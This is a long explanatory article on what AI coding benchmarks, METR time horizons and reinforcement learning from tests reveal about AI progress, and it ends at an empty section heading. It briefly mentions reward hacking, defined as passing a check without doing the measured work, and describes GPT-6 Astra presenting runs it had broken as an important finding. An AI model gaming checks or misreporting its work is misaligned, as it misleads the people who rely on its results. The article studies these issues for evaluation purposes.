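# AI progress in software coding: what it says about AI in general, and how it shapes public understanding

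## What coding ability is and how it is measured

Large language models are AI programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text. People have used them to write code since about 2021. Early systems completed single functions for a programmer, while current ones carry out whole software tasks with little help. AI has improved faster and more visibly at programming than at most other work, so researchers, investors and policymakers often treat progress in coding as a sign of where AI in general is heading. The strength of that inference depends partly on what tests of coding ability measure.

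### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps to finish a programming task. The model itself only produces text, so a program called a scaffold runs the commands in that text and adds the output to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops or reaches its limit on time or text.

Suppose a user of a calendar program reports that weekly meetings appear an hour late after the clocks change in spring. The agent starts with that report and a folder of several hundred files, nearly all of them irrelevant. It searches for words like "repeat" and "timezone", opens the few files that match, and finds a function that computes each meeting by adding 168 hours to the previous one. This causes the error because the week in which the clocks go forward has only 167 hours. A careful agent first writes a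 test, a short piece of code that creates a meeting in March and checks its hour in April, and runs it to confirm that it fails. Then it edits the function to add seven calendar days instead, and the new test passes. It also runs the project's existing tests, and two of them now fail because another file depended on the old behaviour. The agent reads the error messages, repairs that file, runs all the tests again and hands the change to a human for review.

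How well a model codes depends a good deal on its scaffold. *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, a September 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects, compared three products that can all run on Claude 4 Sonnet and found wide gaps between them in everyday use. This is one programmer's impression, but it is a reason to treat a coding score as a measure of the model and its scaffold together.

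"Coding" also covers jobs of very different sizes. The smallest is writing a function, which can be described in a paragraph and checked against a dozen sample inputs with known correct outputs. Early test sets such as HumanEval consist of exercises like this. Fixing an issue in an existing codebase, like the calendar bug, may require changing only a few lines, but the agent has to find them in code that other people wrote and avoid breaking the rest. In a project that takes days, the agent must also choose the structure itself, and early mistakes surface much later. An Interconnects post dates function completion to about 2021, short scripts to 2022 and small projects to 2025, and gives about 2027 as a guess for when agents would build complex production codebases. One reader replied that agents were already doing so.

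### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Programming benchmarks are usually scored automatically, by running tests on the submitted code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, takes real issues from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib, filtered so that each is well specified and a program can check the fix.

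A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows why with fitted curves of score against ability. The curves flatten near 0% and 100%, so models of quite different ability get almost the same score. On a 200-task benchmark, the gap between 96% and 98% is four tasks, so a handful of faulty tasks could produce it.

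A percentage score also has no meaning outside its own benchmark. No single benchmark is both easy enough to measure a model from 2019 and hard enough to measure one from 2025.

### The time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, designed a measure to avoid both problems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

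METR's 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model picks the shell script out of four file names. In a nine-minute task, it repairs the input files of a molecular simulation, and in a 56-minute task, it works out rules from examples and writes a script that uses them to convert data between two formats. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping every feature intact. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

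The agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look through suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means passing the check without doing what the check was meant to measure. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability. With base-2 logarithms, the form that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use in their statistical review, it amounts to:

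p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives the h and b that best match each model's record. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(−b). With b = 0.6, that factor is about 0.55, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

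The same arithmetic converts a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds must rise fourfold. For that, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by b = 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes close to this. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and a fifth of that is about 27 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that relayed METR's results. The two measured horizons imply a slope of about 0.56. Across the models in the original study, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

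The 50% figure is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A particular two-hour job may well be one that GPT-5 is nearly certain to complete or nearly certain to fail, and the user won't know which.

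The 80% figure is the less reliable of the two, because one slope has to describe the whole curve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores how much harder some tasks of the same length are. Since plausible corrections would move it in opposite directions, an 80% horizon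 is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

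### The people behind the human times

The human times come mostly from contractors whom METR paid to do the tasks as fast as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The original study used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is.

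These people were experts in the field but new to the task. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the staff who maintained that code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by someone who knows the project.

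The timings are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the current suite have no usable human timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. On the new suite, the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

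In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR left out the failures, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that counting them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes the best measured horizon to double, changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. An error that lengthens all the task times by the same proportion shifts every model's horizon together and doesn't affect the growth rate, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's number. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the error uneven across tasks.

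### What the horizon leaves out

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long an agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A horizon also can't be converted into the share of jobs that AI can do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job made up of eight-hour days, because METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and checkable by a program, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) writes that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, far more than the suite holds. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the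 degree of automation, since an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways.

Time horizons can also saturate, because estimating them requires tasks that the best models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

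Forecasters often use a broader measure alongside the horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and gives more credit for success on harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

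### Three claims about coding as a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before what it is used to predict. People who call coding a leading indicator of AI progress may mean that coding improves early, that it predicts progress in other fields, or that it causes further progress. Any of these could be true without the others.

Showing that coding improves earlier than other work requires comparing the same models on both at the same date, ideally on a common scale such as human time. METR made a comparison of this kind in its November update, though without a common scale. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept gaining on tasks that a program can check, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical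 arguments. Such a lead could come from something peculiar to code, such as the ease of checking it automatically during training, in which case it would be little help in predicting when other fields will follow.

Coding scores can predict progress in other fields only if scores in those fields rise later, after a delay regular enough to forecast from. Correlations between benchmarks don't show whether such a delay exists, because they would be just as high if every field improved at the same time. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, so models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks covering models released years apart correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything.

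The causal claim is that better coding agents speed up AI research, which then produces better AI of every kind. Benchmark scores cannot establish this. Testing it requires evidence from inside the laboratories about how fast research moves with the agents, how fast it would have moved without them, and how much of the difference comes from extra computing power or staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts such a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning,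 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

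## How far ahead coding is of other kinds of work

The claim that AI's gains are concentrated in coding can mean that coding is ahead in level, with models already doing longer or harder tasks there than elsewhere, or ahead in rate, with models improving faster there. For a given gap in level, the time another field needs to reach coding's current level depends on how fast that field improves. Suppose the best models can handle 100-minute tasks in software and 2-minute tasks in some other field, and both figures double every four months. Software stays fifty times ahead, but fifty is only about 5.6 doublings, so the other field reaches 100 minutes in under two years. If the other field's figure doubled every 20 months instead, getting there would take more than nine years.

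### The record in coding

SWE-bench Verified was the usual coding benchmark for new models from its release in August 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI built it by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then keeping 500 that seemed fair. Early gains were large, but the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, which looked like a slowdown in coding ability.

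According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), much of the fault lay with the benchmark. At least six engineers checked each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

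By these figures, about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty, so a model that solved every fair problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. The best score was already within a few points of that.

Some models still passed faulty problems, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and linked it to roughly the right version of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the text and the fix, down to the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score. The flattening of scores in late 2025 was weak evidence about coding ability in either direction,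 because faulty tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of memorised answers there. Scores on it also rose quickly. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3%, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Top scores were lower in September on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long jobs on the command line. The software company MindStudio reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November the research firm SemiAnalysis already listed that test among saturated benchmarks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

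The hardest of the successors may be *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI built with METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and look at some example tests. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools, and one of the largest tasks took an agent 19 days and cost $2,600.

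One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions failed one test out of 2,001, for a rarely used command. They don't count as solved under the benchmark's strict rule, but Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that when MirrorCode came out, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed the most complex programs. Those results date from about June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models presumably score higher.

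Models have probably seen many of these open-source programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they did seem to have memorised, so memorisation can't be the main explanation for their success, though it may help. A larger reservation about using these results to judge how far coding leads is that the agent can settle any doubt about what the software should do by running the original program, which Epoch AI intended as a precise specification. Few projects, in software or other work, start with a finished version to check against.

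### METR's comparison across fields

AI may be improving just as fast in other fields as in coding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares time horizons in software with those in other fields. It sets METR's own software suite beside driving records for Tesla's Full Self-Driving system and nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

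METR's usual method needs a pass or fail for every task, but most laboratories publish only one percentage for a whole benchmark. Where separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks existed, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only the overall percentage, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict that percentage. It also allowed for lucky guesses. With the symbols of the earlier formula and c for the chance of guessing right, the probability of success becomes:

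p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

For a question with four options c is one quarter, and for an open question it is zero.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, with no guessing. Under this shortcut, a model that scores 50% gets a horizon of one hour, because the task lengths are evenly spaced around that point on a logarithmic scale. A model that scores 80% gets a horizon of 6.8 hours, well beyond the longest task. If the true slope were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same 80% would mean a horizon of only 3.9 hours. METR found this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with an unusually steep slope, where the shortcut gave strong models much longer horizons than the detailed data did. The shortcut worked better on METR's own suite, where its estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always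 within a factor of two.

The human times were even rougher. For contest mathematics, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used times from job interview practice on similar problems: 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR also lengthened some times to allow for people who failed. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, people had succeeded about 72% of the time, so METR divided the length of each recorded demonstration by that figure. Choices like these could easily produce a twofold difference between two fields, but not a fiftyfold one.

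On five of the benchmarks, the best models had horizons of between about 50 and 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. These benchmarks were METR's software tasks, competitive programming, two sets of contest mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Software was in the middle of this group. The horizon on METR's own suite was around 100 minutes and doubled about every four months, while the horizon on problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, doubled about every three months.

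Computer use was far behind. On OSWorld, where the model sees images of the screen and moves a mouse, and on WebArena, where it reads the structure of web pages as text, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the cluster, or a few minutes at most. They were growing about as fast, however, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind, which is consistent with a fiftyfold gap and a four-month doubling time. The OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, so poor aim may explain part of the gap. It can't easily explain the short horizons on WebArena, where models could work from the text.

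Self-driving improved more slowly. METR estimated that the time Tesla's system drives before the driver has to take over doubled only about every 20 months. That figure may be skewed, because drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. It also leaves out Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead but which doesn't publish the data needed. Tesla's system is also a separate product and not a language model, so its slow progress is poor evidence about what the models behind coding agents could learn to do.

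METR left out video questions because the time horizon made no sense for them. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that small drop would put the video length at which it answers half the questions correctly beyond 1,000 minutes, far outside the data. Answering questions about a longer video apparently requires looking through more footage, but not many more steps of reasoning.

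No field showed growth that was clearly slower than exponential. As of mid-2025, the evidence suggested that coding was not ahead of everything else. Its time horizon was longer than that of computer use and grew faster than that of Tesla's driving, but it led mathematics and science questions on neither measure. METR warned that the benchmarks contain almost no management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The main results also left out physical work. In a later note, METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

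### Computer use since 2025

These measurements are now out of date, especially for computer use. Researchers now use OSWorld 2.0, a harder version with 108 complete desktop workflows. In June 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 first, with 20.6%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The June figure gives no credit for partly finished workflows, while OpenAI's may, and this can change scores enormously on long tasks. The fifty-point gap between the two figures is therefore not a reliable measure of progress over those three months. Comparing OpenAI's own two models is safer. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, it also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for the older model, though that would still seem slow to someone watching it work.

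Epoch AI tested the same skill by having models play Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, by clicking on the screen for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models' training data included a good deal about this game, so the researchers also tested its sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, compared with about 95% for top players.

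If computer-use horizons had kept doubling every four months from about two minutes in March 2025, they would have passed an hour by the end of 2026. The new results are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because they are percentages on a different benchmark. They are evidence, though, that models were improving at computer use as well as coding.

### Professional work outside software

Epoch AI tried to test models on work closer to a real job than contest problems or desktop chores. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Staff then graded the results by the standards they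 apply to one another's work.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so the models may be less than 65% of the way there. If a person had submitted their work, every piece would have gone back for revision. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including those two, met the standard either.

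Models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too short a limit on the answers of the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. The code ran without trouble, but the conclusion was worthless. Claude Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and produced a chart with far too much on it, while a staff designer made a simple one.

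Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and a model's weakness at Epoch AI's house style may not matter much elsewhere. Two other benchmarks sample more widely. For GDPval, OpenAI has professionals write tasks from their own fields in private, so that the answers don't leak into training data, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, the best agent had completed 2.5% of those projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 1.7%. Those figures date from 2025, when GPT-5 was current, and are too old to describe the models of late 2026. The reasons for failure may stay relevant for longer. Of the failed projects, 46% fell below professional quality, and another 36% were incomplete or came in unusable files.

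Whole projects are much harder than single assignments, which also affects how to interpret GDPval results. In a report listed on Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI judged that as AI improves on economic benchmarks like this one, it will also become more useful in practice, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

Kan and colleagues object to GDPval for another reason. They think it is wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers only 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, from chip design and law to software engineering. This makes sense for ranking new models, but a sample that leaves out the fields where AI matters least can't show how uneven AI's gains are.

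GDPx is nevertheless a useful check on coding's reputation. The best score on its 206 tasks was 12% at its release on 1 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised it to 19.3% later that month. Kan and colleagues rate this model as bad at software engineering. Scores are low partly because safety filters stop certain models from attempting biology and cybersecurity tasks, and because legal and financial tasks earn nothing unless the whole answer is right. But the low scores also show that a determined author can write tasks in almost any field, including software, that current models mostly fail.

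The writer and business professor Ethan Mollick formed a more favourable view of general ability from everyday use. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in important areas. This is one experienced user's impression, and its definition leaves out most jobs, which involve more than using a computer.

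### How the choice of tasks biases the comparison

Researchers who build benchmarks and companies that train models both prefer tasks that are cheap to run and quick to score. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark author who wants a realistic test has to make better tasks than the companies do. Measured progress is therefore likely to be faster than progress on similar work that no program can grade.

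Testing only the tasks that a program can check skews the results in every field, but by different amounts. Suppose models succeed at 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of the rest in two occupations, but 80% of the work is checkable in the first and only 20% in the second. On a benchmark made of checkable tasks, the models would score 90% in both and appear equally good at the two jobs. Across all the work, they would succeed at 78% of tasks in the first occupation and 42% in the second.

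METR's 2025 cluster has this weakness because its measure of science was a set of multiple-choice questions. Answering them is the part of science most like a programming exercise, and scientists spend much of their time on other work. Software engineers also do work that no test can score, so coding benchmarks overstate what the models can do too. If a larger share of software work than of scientific work can be checked, coding has a lead over science as a whole that the time horizons couldn't show. That assumption is plausible, but none of these studies measures it.

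The timing of benchmarks introduces a different bias, which distorts measured rates of progress. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and believes that most benchmark authors do the same. A benchmark built this way will almost certainly show rapid improvement soon after its release, while a field where nobody expects progress may get no benchmark. METR found exponential growth in every field it examined, but this may be partly because fields without such growth had no benchmark to examine.

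Removing tasks that models have learned to do can also lower a test's average score. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its staff test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful, but the average then covers only the remaining work. An organisation could automate half its tasks this way while the average score on the rest stayed at 65%.

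For these reasons, scores of 80% on SWE-bench Pro, 65% on Epoch AI's staff tasks and 19% on GDPx don't show which kind of work is furthest ahead. Comparisons are more reliable when the same people grade different kinds of work by the same standard, as Epoch AI did.

### What remains of the claim

AI models also do very well in mathematics, so coding is not the only kind of work in which they are ahead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI also calculates separate versions of its capabilities index for different subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a record 170 in mathematics at its release and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. These index scores rank models against one another, so they don't mean that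 GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than at programming. They do show that the leading model in one of these subjects can trail another laboratory's model in the other.

The evidence suggests that how well AI performs depends more on the kind of task than on the field. In late 2026, models are strongest at specific assignments that involve text or data and have results that can be definitively checked. Much of programming fits this description, but so do contest mathematics and science questions, and METR's comparison shows no sign that coding improves faster than either. Coding is ahead of open-ended research and design, where staff at Epoch AI and METR found the same weakness in models' judgement. In 2025, it was also far ahead of work that models do by looking at a screen.

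AI is better at coding than at open-ended work, but it is much less certain whether it is also improving faster at coding, because hardly anyone has measured open-ended work twice in the same way. When the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job in February 2026, the models failed every task. Eight months later, the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger set of tasks with a different scoring system. Those results suggest fast improvement, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for software.

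## Why coding improved first

AI models are strongest at tasks whose results can be definitively checked, and AI laboratories use the same kind of checks to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program checks each one, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that passed. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* names OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) as the first models to succeed with it. By December 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy was calling this method the standard new stage of training, in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

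### Learning from tests

Reinforcement learning only works on a model that can already program a little. Models get that far in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes a lot of code. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks whose solutions can be checked reliably.

Public code repositories are a good source of these. Programmers usually change a shared project by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the code. Many pull requests fix a reported bug and add tests for it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it turns these pull requests into training tasks. Its software separates the fix from the new tests and restores the project to its state before the fix. It then checks that the new tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

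If the calendar bug from earlier were such a task, the model would get the complaint about late meetings and a copy of the old code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a setup in which the model has only a command line, which it uses to search and edit the code and run tests. When it finishes, a program runs hidden tests in the same sandbox. The attempt scores 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

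The model chooses its words partly at random, so eight attempts at the same bug will differ. One may add seven calendar days to each meeting, while another wrongly changes how the program displays the time. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A, the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58.

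Training then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, making the tokens (short pieces of text) in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. The algorithm limits how far these probabilities can move in one step, so that a few lucky attempts don't distort the model.

Rare results have the most influence. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task half the time will produce a group with both passes and failures more than 99% of the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, only about 8% of groups are mixed. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and developers need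 harder ones as it improves.

A task that the model never solves may also be faulty. The Qwen Team found that such tasks were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions.

Another weakness is that one score covers the whole attempt. An agent might find the faulty calendar function immediately and then break another file, and training would discourage the good search along with the bad edit. This partly averages out over many attempts, because good searches occur more often in attempts that pass. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) investigates a more precise signal, which is possible because software can be restored to an earlier state. The agent returns to a point partway through an attempt and takes a different action, and the tests show whether that works better.

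### From comparing text to running code

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), the first large project to apply this kind of training to real software issues, scored each proposed fix by how closely its text resembled the human programmer's fix, rather than by running tests. Running real projects was expensive at the time, and few came with a ready-made environment. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The project trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, or about 820,000 attempts over 1,600 steps.

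The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified by writing 500 candidate fixes for each problem and using tests to choose one. This was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. When given the relevant files and a single try, the model scored 5.4% before training and 34.8% afterwards, but much of this gain came from learning the required format, which the original model got right only 12.2% of the time. A version that had learned the format by imitating worked examples scored 29.6%. The five-point difference between the two trained versions is a better estimate of what reinforcement learning added.

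Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for an exact match with the human fix and 0 for anything else. The average reward stayed close to zero throughout training, because programmers can fix most bugs in many ways and the model almost never produced the same text. Scoring by similarity gave partial credit, but it still penalised correct fixes that were written differently from the human one. Tests avoid this problem because they check what the code does.

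Much of the later work has gone into building environments where tests can run. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces how collections of these environments grew. SWE-Gym turned real GitHub issues into training tasks, and SWE-smith added tens of thousands more by inserting artificial bugs into real projects. By February 2026, *SWE-Universe* (2026) had 807,693 tasks, built automatically from pull requests in many programming languages. A Qwen model trained on them scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

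Models can also produce their own tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model plants bugs in real projects and learns to repair them. When given simple instructions, it produced only superficial one-line bugs. The researchers also turned its failed repairs into new, harder bugs, so the difficulty could rise as the model improved.

In November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed scores on SWE-bench Verified of 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. Better training on code does not explain the whole rise from 41%. The newer systems differ in many other ways, and OpenAI's audit suggests that leaked answers inflate the top scores on this benchmark. On NL2Repo, where an agent has to write a complete project from a description, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3%.

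### Which kinds of work suit this training

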